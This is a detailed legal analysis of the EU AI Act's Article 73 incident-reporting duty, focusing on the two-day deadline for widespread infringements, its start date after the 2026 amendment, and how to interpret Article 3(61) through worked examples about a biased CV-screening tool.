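# Widespread infringement under the EU AI Act and its two-day reporting deadline

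## Who must report, about which systems, and from when

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires a company that puts a high-risk AI system on the market to tell the authorities when that system leads to serious harm. Article 73 sets the deadlines. The shortest applies to widespread infringements (roughly, breaches of EU law that harm the shared interests of people in several Member States) and to serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. In both cases the company must report immediately, and no later than two days after it (or, where applicable, the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident.

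Under the better reading of the Act's dates, nobody has to meet the two-day reporting deadline before 2 December 2027. The reason depends on whom the Act binds and which systems it counts as high-risk.

### Roles and systems

The provider has the duty to report. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their authority in a professional activity. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool, the bank is the deployer and the firm whose name is on the tool is the provider. A bank that builds its own tool is both. The Act uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain.

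Article 73 concerns high-risk AI systems only, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. The first runs through product law: the system is a safety component of a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The second way is through use. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a law firm's guide, goes through the areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and social security, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. A provider can still escape the label by documenting that its system, though used in one of these areas, poses no significant risk. A system outside both annexes can do harm in ten countries without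 triggering Article 73. (The most powerful general-purpose models have their own reporting duty, in Article 55.)

Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in each Member State where the incident occurred. Germany's default authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, under the *KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). Member States had to name their authorities by August 2025, but DLA Piper describes progress as slower than expected. For some systems, the AI Office, a Commission department, replaces the national authority.

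### The guidance is still a draft

Article 73(7) gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to publish guidance on the reporting duty. The Commission missed that date. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *AI Act* (2025) consultation page. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

The European Commission does not appear to have published a final version of its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* by December 2026, so the draft remains the main official reading. The consultation page still showed the text as a draft in May. DLA Piper's list of Commission guidelines, as of November, has nothing on Article 73, but this is weak evidence because the list omits the draft too. The draft is plainly unfinished. Several lists of examples end in bracketed dots, and a sentence on when to contact the bodies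 that certify products stops at the colon. The draft also predates the July 2026 amendment, which matters especially for machinery.

### Four harms and three deadlines

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. It groups death and serious harm to health as the first kind, but Article 73 sets a separate reporting deadline for deaths.

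| Event | Latest report after awareness |
|---|---|
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |

These deadlines are the latest a provider can report. Under the 15-day rule, it must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. Under the two-day rule, which has no such condition, it must report immediately, and the two days run from awareness of the incident.

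The term "indirectly" is broad. The European Commission's draft guidance uses a but-for test, under which an incident is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. If a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relying on the result treats the patient wrongly, the patient's injury counts. The Commission would exclude harm that stems from users' own unexpected errors or misuse that no one could reasonably foresee.

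The Act uses the word "serious" for every kind of harm except infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission still thinks a provider should report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and do so on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The Commission set this threshold because authorities would otherwise receive too many reports that need no action. But the large-scale requirement is not in Article 3(49), and a court could reject it.

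For disruptions of critical infrastructure, "irreversible" is a harder condition to meet than "serious". Critical infrastructure means any asset, facility, network or system that is necessary for an essential service. The European Commission sets a fairly low bar for a "serious" disruption, and its examples include "disruption in social and economic activities". Its examples of irreversible disruption are a substation or rail junction that takes years to replace, contaminated soil or water, and civil registries that nobody can reconstruct. A blackout that engineers fix by the evening would not qualify, however many people it affected. If the provider cannot yet tell whether the damage is permanent, the Commission still wants an initial report within the two days.

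### When the duty starts

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force six days before that date. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the main duties of their providers and deployers. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems.

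Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The amendment did not change the text of Article 73 or of Article 3(61), which defines widespread infringement. The European Commission's online edition of the Act flags every amended passage, and its *Article 73*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, has no such flag.

Published accounts differ on whether the reporting duty already applies. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial edition of the Act, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The law firm White & Case stresses in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the postponement is limited to Chapter III and does not affect other obligations relevant to high-risk systems, though its example is transparency, not incident reporting. When lawmakers reached their provisional deal in May 2026, Pinsent Masons, another law firm, counted incident reporting among the high-risk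 rules they were delaying. The Slovenian regulator AKOS dates the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, without singling out Article 73.

The later dates fit the law better. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk AI systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. Under Article 111(2), apart from its prohibitions, the Regulation applies to a high-risk system already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. This limit covers every high-risk system on sale today. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plans that providers need under Article 72, which would be an odd date if providers had needed those plans since August 2026.

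Still, the Parliament and the Council could have settled this with one line in Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, but they didn't. For now, Article 73 is in force but probably binds no one. A provider whose system causes a cross-border infringement in December 2026 may have to report it under other laws, such as data protection law, but missing the two-day deadline would probably not breach the AI Act.

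### Systems already on the market

The exemption in Article 111(2) will still apply after the start dates because it has no general expiry. According to the recitals to the European Union's amendment, it applies to a type and model, not to each unit. A provider that lawfully put one unit on the market before the cut-off may therefore keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. The cut-off moves with the new deadlines, as a table in SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms.

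The provider of a CV-sorting tool that first goes on sale in October 2027 could still be selling it in 2031 without any reporting duty under Article 73, including the duty to report a widespread infringement within two days. If the design changes significantly, the exemption ends and the provider must comply in full. How often this will happen is hard to predict, because software changes constantly and the amendment gives no test for what counts as "significant". The closest term defined in Article 3 is "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

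Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. For other systems, the two-day rule will cover few at first and more as providers launch new products and redesign old ones.

### Providers with a narrower duty

Some providers will have to report only one of the four harms, the infringement of fundamental rights. This narrower duty applies to providers of AI in medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (Article 73(10)) and to providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting obligations under other EU law (Article 73(9)).

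The scope of Article 73(9) largely determines how much of the two-day rule still applies to infrastructure. Two directives already require operators of essential services to report disruptions. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive gives them 24 hours. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Both cover the infrastructure sectors in Annex III: digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. In its draft guidance, the European Commission concludes that all AI systems in this part of Annex III fall under the narrower duty in Article 73(9). If so, a provider whose system permanently disables a substation would not have to report it under Article 73, and the infrastructure deadline would cover almost none of the systems it seems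 to have been written for.

That conclusion goes further than the article does. Under Article 73(9), the duty depends on whether the *provider* is subject to the other reporting law. The two directives bind the grid company or the waterworks, but the software firm that sold them the control system may not have to report under either. The European Commission also seems to assume the opposite elsewhere in the same draft. It would have an AI provider who learns that a customer has reported a severe disruption under NIS2 treat the event as a serious incident under the AI Act if the disruption is irreversible and the AI system caused it. For infrastructure systems in Annex III, that instruction would have almost no purpose if their providers never had to report disruptions. The Commission is more careful with banks and public administrations, and applies the narrower duty only insofar as those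 bodies themselves have to report under the directives.

As Article 73(9) is worded, the two-day rule still applies to outside vendors, but not to a utility that provides its own system and already reports under an equivalent law. Under the Commission's reading, the rule applies only in marginal cases, such as when AI in pressure equipment (an Annex I product) wrecks a power station. Vendors would be prudent to plan for two days until the final guidance resolves the question.

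The amendment also shrinks this group in another way. An infrastructure system is high-risk under Annex III only if it works as a safety component, and the amendment excludes AI that serves solely to optimise performance or improve efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A tool that reduces a water company's pumping costs may therefore fall outside Article 73.

Providers with the narrower duty must still report infringements of fundamental rights, so this has little effect on the part of the two-day rule that covers widespread infringements. The European Commission gives the example of a system that decides where to cut power during shortages and, because it uses a proxy for household income, repeatedly cuts off poor districts. The Commission treats financial firms similarly because they already report technical failures under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience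 Act. A lender whose model rejects applicants from mostly minority postcodes would still have to report. If either system did the same thing across several Member States, the two-day deadline could apply.

Article 73 no longer applies to machinery. The European Commission's draft guidance still lists machinery with lifts and toys as subject to the reporting duty, which was correct in 2025, but the European Union has since moved it to Section B of Annex I, alongside cars and aircraft, where sectoral law governs instead. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 73, among other provisions, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, but it does not have to copy the two-day deadline. Lifts and toys are still covered by Article 73. The amendment lets the Commission relax some AI Act duties for products that stay in Section A, but not the reporting duty,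 because that power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25.

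## Deciding whether an infringement is widespread

When an infringement of fundamental rights is also widespread, the provider's deadline drops from 15 days to two. Article 73(3) is the only operative provision of the Act that uses the term "widespread infringement", as Ukrow (2025), in *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, a German legal commentary, points out. The definition in Article 3(61) therefore has one job, which is to pick out the two-day cases. It breaks down into these tests:

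1. Someone has acted, or failed to act.
2. The act or omission is contrary to Union law protecting the interest of individuals.
3. It has harmed, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of individuals.
4. It reaches far enough across borders. Limb (a), the cross-border test, needs affected people in at least two Member States other than a "home" state. Limb (b), the three-state test, needs one operator to be doing much the same thing at the same time in at least three Member States.

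Whether an infringement has to pass both limbs or only one is unclear, because the word that should connect them is missing.

### The consumer-law model

The European Parliament (2023) added the definition in its amendments of 14 June 2023. The definition closely follows Article 3(3) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017), the Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation, which governs how national consumer authorities work together. Ukrow thinks interpretations of the consumer definition can give some guidance on the AI Act's. That helps, but the AI Act leaves out several useful parts of the earlier regulation.

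| | Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the limbs | "or" | None |
| Laws covered | Listed in an annex | No list |
| Collective harm | Actual or potential harm to "a number of consumers" | No definition |
| Home state | Where the act originated or took place, where the responsible trader is established, or where the trader's evidence or assets are | Where the act originated or took place, where the provider (or its representative) is, or where an infringing deployer is established |
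| Limb (b) covers | "acts or omissions" | One "act or omission" |

These gaps matter more in the AI Act than in consumer law, because an AI provider has to apply nearly the same definition within two days, possibly with very few facts. Consumer authorities use their definition to decide when to coordinate an investigation, and they have time to debate what it means.

The Parliament also wanted a separate category, again taken from consumer law, for infringements affecting at least two-thirds of the Member States and two-thirds of the EU's population. The final Act doesn't include it, so an infringement in three countries has the same deadline as one in all 27.

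### Whose act, and against which law

The European Commission interprets "act or omission" broadly in its draft guidance, as anything causally related to the high-risk AI system. Selling a biased tool would count, as would failing to repair a known fault. The draft does not specify whether the act has to cause the system's behaviour or result from it.

An AI system can't break the law, so the provider has to work out which person or company did. This matters because the cross-border test starts from the infringer's location and the three-state test requires the same operator throughout.

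If a hiring tool marks down women, the employer who rejects them may be breaching equality law. The vendor may also have infringed Union law by omission if it failed to examine its data for bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, or to take steps against that bias, as Article 10 of the AI Act requires of providers.

That omission counts only if the AI Act is itself a law "protecting the interest of individuals", which it very probably is. Ukrow lists anti-discrimination, data protection, digital and consumer law as areas that may qualify, and argues that protecting individuals need not be a law's only or main purpose. The interest can be of any type, including economic, ecological, cultural or democratic.

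An open category like this takes in new laws automatically, but it gives a compliance team nothing to check against. It also leaves a technical gap, because much of EU equality law consists of directives, which bind Member States. Private employers have to obey the national laws that implement them. The consumer regulation avoids this gap by covering directives "as transposed" into national law. The AI Act has no such phrase, so on a very literal reading an employer that discriminates would breach only national law. A court is unlikely to accept that reading, because it would exclude from the definition much of the law that protects people from biased hiring tools. A breach of a national rule that is not based on EU law does fall outside the definition.

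### Collective interests

Consumer law requires only harm to "a number of consumers" and sets no minimum. For the AI Act, Ukrow draws on Directive 2020/1828, on group actions by consumers, and includes both the general interest and the interests of a group of individuals.

The European Commission describes a collective interest as one that a group of people shares and Union law protects, and says it may conflict with individual preferences. Its three examples are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. These are public goods, and harm to them is different from the combined losses of individual consumers.

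Women who lose job opportunities because of a biased tool fit all of these descriptions, since they share a legally protected interest in equal treatment. But the Commission's examples here are all public goods, which is strange because the draft uses biased recruitment as an example elsewhere. If the final guidance keeps only these examples, some providers will conclude that discrimination is an individual matter and take 15 days to report it.

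Published commentary does little to fill the gap. DLA Piper (2025) mentions broad industry criticism of undefined and vague terms in the definition of a serious incident. That criticism applies at least as well to "collective interests", which the Commission covers in two short paragraphs. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) covers recruitment bias and mentions widespread infringements without explaining what they are.

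Under Article 3(61), likely harm is enough, although a provider may not have to report until actual harm occurs.

### Counting Member States

For the cross-border test, a provider lists the Member States where the affected people live, excluding its home state, and at least two must remain. Residence counts, so a woman who lives in Salzburg and applies for a job in Munich adds Austria to the list. (The English and French texts refer to people "residing" in a Member State, while the German text refers only to people "in" one, which is less clear about cross-border applicants.) If a provider is from outside the EU, its home state is where its authorised representative, the person it appoints to act for it in the Union, is located. An American vendor with a representative in Dublin would therefore have Ireland as its home state.

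The three-state test includes the home state. If an Irish provider's tool discriminates in Ireland, Germany and Austria, all three count. But the infringement must have common features and occur concurrently, and the same operator must commit it.

Common features can be "the same unlawful practice or the same interest being infringed". The Parliament's version, in the German text that Ukrow reproduces, had "and" instead of "or", so the final test is easier to meet. For example, a tool that marks down women in Germany and older applicants in Austria involves two different practices, but arguably one interest, equal treatment. The final German text refers to "general" features instead of "common" ones. This looks like a translation error, because the Parliament's German version and the final French text both have "common".

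The European Commission explains "concurrently" only as meaning that the harmful practices or infringements must happen simultaneously. This ties the timing to the practice, not to each injury. A tool that runs in three countries all spring would meet this condition even if it rejects a German applicant in March and a Belgian one in May. It would not if the vendor withdrew it from Germany before launching it in Austria.

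It is harder to decide whether an infringement that has already stopped is widespread. The European Union's consumer regulation expressly covers infringements that ended before enforcement began. The AI Act has no equivalent provision, and limb (b) requires that the infringement "is occurring" concurrently. A provider that switches its tool off on discovering the bias might argue that the infringement is no longer occurring. That argument is weak because limb (b) also covers an act that "has caused" harm, and it does not help the provider under the cross-border test.

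### A worked example

An Irish company sells CV-screening software, a use that the European Commission lists as high-risk. In the first two rows below, the product itself is biased against women because the provider neglected its duties under Article 10, so the provider is the infringer. In the last row, the product works properly, but a German employer sets it up to filter out women.

| Where the affected applicants live | Infringer | Cross-border test (a) | Three-state test (b) |
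|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Austria and Belgium | Irish provider | Met: three states besides Ireland | Met: three states |
| Germany and Austria | Irish provider | Met: two states besides Ireland | Not met: two states |
| Germany and Austria | German employer | Met if Ireland is the home state, not met if Germany is | Not met: two states |

If Belgium is included, the infringement is widespread on any reading. If Belgium is excluded, the deadline depends on how the missing "or" is interpreted. It is two days if meeting either test is enough, and 15 days if the provider's omission has to meet both. If a handful of applicants in Ireland were also affected, the deadline would no longer depend on the missing "or", because Ireland counts towards the three-state test.

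The first two results also depend on treating the provider as the infringer. If an authority looked only at the employers who rejected the women, it would see several separate infringements by different operators, each mostly affecting people in the employer's own country. It might then find that none of them is widespread.

### The missing "or"

In the English text, only a semicolon separates the limbs of the definition, with no "or". The French text published by the Council of the EU has no "ou" and the German text has no "oder", so a careless English edit doesn't explain the missing word. The Parliament's German version lacked it too. No corrigendum appears to have added it, since the English text was the same in October 2026, after the amendment.

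Elsewhere, the Act usually shows whether the items in a list are alternatives or are all required. Article 3(45) joins two kinds of law enforcement authority with "or", and Article 6(1) expressly requires both of its conditions for high-risk products. Article 3(61) neither joins its two conditions with "or" nor says that both are required.

Some arguments support requiring both limbs. They follow the word "which" like a list of properties that one act must have. A provider facing a penalty could also argue that it shouldn't suffer for the lawmakers' unclear drafting. And the European Commission explains "occurring concurrently", which appears only in limb (b), as if it were part of every widespread infringement. But the Commission never discusses how the limbs relate to each other, so its explanation may just be loosely worded.

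The case for "or" is stronger. If an infringement had to pass both tests, the cross-border test in limb (a) would exclude almost nothing that limb (b) did not already exclude. An act that harms people in three Member States still harms people in two of them when the home state is left out, so nearly every act that met limb (b) would also meet limb (a).

Read as alternatives, the two tests cover different cases. The cross-border test covers a single act whose effects spread abroad, while the three-state test covers an operator that does the same thing locally in several countries, such as a retailer whose branches in Germany, Austria and Belgium each set a hiring tool to reject women. Each branch harms only local applicants, so the infringement looks widespread only when someone considers all three together.

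The drafting history supports this. In the Parliament's version, limb (b) had its own opening, which used the plural "acts or omissions", as the consumer definition still does. In the final text, both limbs share an opening in the singular, so limb (b) requires a single act to have common features, which only makes sense for two or more acts. Most likely, someone merged two separate definitions and nobody corrected the wording.

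Ukrow also treats the limbs as variants, as in consumer law. His summary is too strict for limb (a), because it requires actual or potential effects in at least three Member States. In the example without Belgium, the harm is only in Germany and Austria, and the text does not require harm in Ireland, where the provider is.

A court would probably read the definition as if "or" joined its two limbs. Until one does, or the Commission addresses the point in its final guidance, a provider whose case meets only one limb should work to the two-day deadline, because if that reading is wrong, it will only have rushed its report.

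### Which home state to leave out

Whether the German employer's misuse meets limb (a) depends on which home state is excluded. The limb lists three possibilities, joined this time by "or": the state where the act originated or took place, the state where "the provider concerned" is, and, if the deployer commits the infringement, the state where the deployer is established. Here the first and third are Germany, and the second is Ireland. Excluding Germany leaves only Austria, which isn't enough, while excluding only Ireland leaves both Germany and Austria.

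The test can't, as a general rule, leave out every state on the list, because an act often takes place where it does its harm, and the test would then exclude the people it is meant to count. One link to another country has to be enough. The same problem arises in consumer law. Suppose a French trader cheats German consumers and keeps the money in a German bank. If the location of the assets ruled Germany out, the case would not count as cross-border, even though the German authority plainly needs help from France.

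The question is whether the location of a provider that did nothing wrong is such a link. The European Union's consumer regulation refers to the trader "responsible for the act or omission". The AI Act's phrase, "the provider concerned", is vaguer and could mean whoever made the system. Under that reading, the German employer's misuse would be widespread if it had bought an Irish tool but not if it had bought a German one, even though the same applicants would lose the same jobs. It makes more sense to use the infringer's location, as the condition attached to the deployer's state suggests. Germany is then the home state and Austria is the only other state affected, so the infringement is not widespread.

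Unlike consumer law, the AI Act has no lesser category for infringements that harm people in just one other Member State. The employer's misuse would therefore fall under the ordinary 15-day rule, if the provider has to report it at all. The Commission's exception for unforeseeable misuse may not apply, because a provider could fairly easily foresee a recruiter filtering by gender.

### Harm from several operators

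"The same operator" does not have to be the only one at fault. Suppose one company's software extracts data from CVs, another's ranks the candidates, and the combination disadvantages women in Germany, Austria and Belgium. If both companies breached their own duties in all three countries, each counts as "the same operator" and can meet the three-state test. If the fault lies only in how a customer connected the two products, the customer is the infringer, and the test depends on how many states that customer's infringement affected.

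Neither limb allows a provider or an authority to add together parallel harms caused by different operators. If three vendors each sell a biased tool in a different Member State, women in all three suffer the same discrimination at the same time. Limb (b) excludes this case because no operator is active in more than one of those states. Limb (a) does not require the same operator, but it applies to a single act, and each vendor's act harms people in only one country. The definition in the European Union's consumer regulation has the same limit, though the regulation preserves the authorities' right to act against several traders for similar infringements.

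Infringements by corporate groups may also fail to count as widespread. Consumer law's definition of a trader includes one that acts through others in its name or on its behalf. The AI Act's definition of a deployer has no such wording, so a bank's subsidiaries in three countries may be three deployers, even if head office chose the tool and its settings. A provider should check whether head office itself controlled the use before concluding that no single operator was involved.

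The three vendors might also have built their tools on the same general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's text of Article 3, a company that develops such a model and puts it on the market is a provider, and every provider is an operator. If the bias came from the model and the developer broke Union law in supplying it, the developer would be the "same operator". But the three vendors would still have to report the infringement, and each may know only about complaints in its own country.

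## Which widespread infringements must be reported, and why so quickly

Article 73(3) sets the two-day deadline for "a widespread infringement or a serious incident" of the kind in Article 3(49)(b), which concerns critical infrastructure. Read alone, that phrase has two separate triggers, so a provider would have to report every widespread infringement, even one that has not yet harmed anyone.

But the two-day deadline applies to "the report referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 requires reports only of serious incidents. On this reading, a widespread infringement shortens the deadline for a report the provider must already make, but does not itself create a duty to report.

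According to paragraph 32 of the European Commission's draft guidance, Article 73(3) covers a widespread infringement only if it also qualifies as a serious incident.

### A separate trigger?

The Commission gives no reasons for this reading, and its own descriptions of the duty don't always fit it. Paragraph 4 of the same draft applies the duty to "serious incidents and widespread infringements", as if the two were separate, and A&O Shearman describes the duty in the same way. The Commission's non-binding summary of Article 73 lists "widespread infringements or deaths" as the events that need an immediate report.

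These descriptions prove little, because the summary also lists deaths separately, although a death is plainly a serious incident under Article 3(49). Article 73(4) first mentions "the death of a person" and then refers to it as "the serious incident".

The rest of the Act supports the Commission's reading. Article 73 is titled "Reporting of serious incidents". For both events, the two days run from awareness of "that incident". After reporting, the provider must investigate "the serious incident", and national authorities must notify the Commission of "any serious incident". If a widespread infringement were reportable on its own, Article 73 would not require anyone to investigate it or notify the Commission of it. Recital 155, which summarises what providers must report, lists the four harms and leaves out widespread infringements.

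Treating widespread infringement as a separate trigger would also make the reporting duty much too broad, because the definition in Article 3(61) does not mention AI systems. On a literal reading, a company that sells a high-risk CV tool and also runs misleading advertisements in three countries would have two days to report the advertisements to the AI authority, which nobody can have intended. Anyone who argues for a separate trigger therefore has to read a link to the AI system into the text, and the requirement of a serious incident already provides one.

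### Two definitions and one set of facts

The Commission's rule is harder to apply than it looks because, strictly speaking, a widespread infringement can never be a serious incident. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system, while a widespread infringement is something that a person or company does or fails to do.

In the example of the Irish company, the CV-screening tool is biased against women in Germany, Austria and Belgium because the company neglected its duties under Article 10. That neglect is the widespread infringement. It does not make the bias a serious incident, because Article 3(49)(c) requires a malfunction that leads to an infringement, and here the infringement led to the malfunction. The serious incident comes later, when employers rely on the tool and break equality law by rejecting women. The widespread infringement and the serious incident therefore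 involve different breaches by different companies.

It makes more sense to ask whether the same course of events satisfies both definitions than whether a single breach does. The Commission's broad reading of "act or omission", which requires only a causal relation to the system, supports this approach. If a single breach had to satisfy both definitions, the Irish company would probably have 15 days, since each employer's breach is local, and the two-day rule would apply mainly to employers, banks and other deployers that operate in several countries. The Commission could easily settle this in the final guidance.

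Most reportable cases will probably involve fundamental rights, though any of the four harms can be part of one. Suppose a manufacturer skips a required test of an AI lift controller, and its lifts seriously injure passengers in three countries. The manufacturer would have 15 days to report the injuries alone, but the widespread infringement shortens the deadline to two. If a passenger dies, Article 73(4) allows 10 days and Article 73(3) allows two, with no rule on which takes priority. A provider that reports within two days meets both deadlines.

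Some of the Commission's examples of collective interests fit its rule better than others. Harm to the environment or public health can easily match a harm in Article 3(49), but harm to democratic institutions has no direct match. If a high-risk system misleads voters in three countries, the provider has to report it only if the system also leads to a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The EU Charter's voting rights cover European and municipal elections but not national ones, so the provider might have to base its report on another right, such as freedom of information.

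### Harm that has not happened yet

An act can be a widespread infringement if it is merely likely to cause harm, whereas a serious incident must lead to one of the listed harms. Suppose the Irish company's testers find that an update has made its tool mark women down, and they withdraw the update before any employer uses the new scores. The fault could have spread across Europe, but under the Commission's reading, Article 73 requires no report because nobody has rejected an applicant as a result.

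Lawmakers seem to have chosen to limit reporting to incidents that cause actual harm. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act included incidents that "might have led or might lead" to harm. The Medical Devices Regulation still has that phrase, but the final AI Act does not. In its draft guidance, the Commission also cites the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose framework it wants to follow where possible. Article 73 covers only what the OECD calls "AI incidents", which cause actual harm, and not "AI hazards", which could cause harm.

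If women have lost job opportunities and the tool is the likely reason, the provider can't wait for proof that the tool was the cause before reporting. It also doesn't have to wait for a rejected applicant to complain, because Article 3(49)(c) requires a breach of the law, not a proven loss.

The word "likely" still has an effect under the Commission's reading. Suppose the tool has already rejected thousands of women in Germany, and Austrian employers will start using it on Monday with the same fault. The serious incident in Germany and the likely harm in Austria involve two Member States besides Ireland, which is enough for the cross-border test. The company would therefore have two days to report, even though nobody in Austria has been harmed yet. If the Commission's reading made this part of Article 3(61) redundant, that would be a good argument for a separate trigger, but it doesn't.

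A provider that catches a fault early may also have to report it under Article 20. That article requires a provider to investigate immediately and inform the market surveillance authorities when it learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A fault that is still live in customers' systems probably presents such a risk, though an update that nobody has used may no longer do so once the provider withdraws it.

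### What counts as "large scale"

The Commission would add a threshold for fundamental rights, so that only significant interference on a large scale must be reported. It argues on legal grounds that the phrase "intended to protect fundamental rights" needs a narrow reading because Article 73 covers only serious incidents. This is close to circular, because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident without requiring these infringements to be serious. The practical argument about the number of reports is better.

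Besides biased recruitment, the Commission's examples are a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. The Commission gives no numerical threshold for "widespread". AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms, asks for objective criteria in its *Consultation Response* (2025) and points to the draft's treatment of property, where damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. AFME also objects that other parts of the draft seem to include single incidents. One of the Commission's examples of indirect harm does involve a single person, who loses a loan after a credit-scoring system wrongly flags them.

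BSA (2025), which represents software companies, likewise asked for a proportionate definition of a serious incident. The European Commission itself seems unsure where the threshold is. In the *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, a questionnaire that accompanied the draft, it asked for examples of infringements that would and would not meet it.

The threshold might seem to push most cross-border rights cases from the 15-day deadline into the two-day one. In fact it does not shorten the deadline for any case. It removes small cases from Article 73 altogether, and many of the cross-border cases that remain are large enough to be widespread infringements as well. For the Irish company's biased tool, the results would be:

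| Women wrongly rejected | Article 3(49) as worded | With the Commission's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One each in Germany, Austria and Belgium | 2 days if three people can share a collective interest, otherwise 15 | No report |
| Thousands in Germany only | 15 days | 15 days |
| Thousands in Germany and Ireland | 15 days | 15 days |
| Thousands in Germany, Austria and Belgium | 2 days | 2 days |

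The cross-border cases that keep the 15-day deadline are mainly those that affect too few countries or involve several unrelated operators. No provider has yet had to report under these rules, so nobody knows how many such cases there will be.

The first row is the risky one for providers. If a court rejected the Commission's threshold, a case that a provider had judged too small to report could turn out to have had a two-day deadline.

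The draft also leaves open whether to count victims in each country or across the EU. If a tool wrongly rejects 40 women in each of ten Member States, no single country has many victims, but together there are 400. Adding them up seems right, because the two-day rule is about harm that spreads. But employers can't calculate the total, because each knows only its own applicants. AFME says it is unclear whether the large-scale condition applies to deployers.

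AFME would go further and exempt infringements of fundamental rights that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already covers. This could remove much of the two-day rule for banks. The Commission can't create this exemption through guidance, because Article 73(9) expressly keeps the duty to report these infringements. AFME also overstates the duplication. The GDPR requires reports of personal data breaches, such as leaks, but a credit model can discriminate against a whole neighbourhood without any such breach.

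### How the term reached Article 73

The European Parliament first wanted to use the term "widespread infringement" for a different purpose. Amendment 612 of its June 2023 position proposed a new Article 66a, under which national authorities could jointly investigate a suspected widespread infringement "with a Union dimension", the stricter category that the final Act omits.

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the official publication of its amendments, includes a proposed recital that lists the Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation among the laws the Act would leave unaffected.

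The final Act still allows joint investigations, but Article 74(11) limits them to categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more Member States. The definition of widespread infringement therefore lost its original purpose.

Neither the Commission nor the Parliament proposed a two-day deadline. The Commission's 2021 proposal gave providers 15 days to report any serious incident, and the Parliament wanted 72 hours. The final Act keeps 15 days as the general rule and adds shorter deadlines for certain events, which looks like a compromise. The texts do not show who put widespread infringements into the two-day group, or why.

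### The medical-device model

The deadlines almost certainly come from Article 87 of the Medical Devices Regulation, which has the same three periods in very similar wording. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 for developers of general-purpose models, contains related deadlines.

| Latest report | Medical Devices Regulation | AI Act, Article 73 | Code of Practice |
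|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious public health threat | Widespread infringement; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | None | None | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| 10 days | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | Death | Death |
| 15 days | Other serious incidents | Other serious incidents | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations |

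A serious public health threat is, roughly, an event that could cause an imminent risk of death or serious illness and may need prompt action. The Medical Devices Regulation includes such threats in its definition of a serious incident, so they are clearly reportable, and Article 87 sets a shorter deadline for them.

The AI Act puts "widespread infringement" in the same place in the sentence, but does not add it to the definition of a serious incident. This probably explains the dispute over whether it is a separate trigger for reporting. The wording also favours the Commission's answer, because the sentence it seems to be copied from only changes a deadline.

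### Why two days?

No recital appears to explain the two-day deadline. In its draft guidance, the European Commission gives early warning, accountability, timely corrective measures and public trust as aims of Article 73 as a whole, but these apply equally to incidents with a 15-day deadline. The closest to a documented reason is Article 73(2), which requires the reporting period to take account of the incident's severity.

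Severity alone can't explain the two-day deadline, because a provider has 10 days to report a death but only two to report a biased CV tool in three countries.

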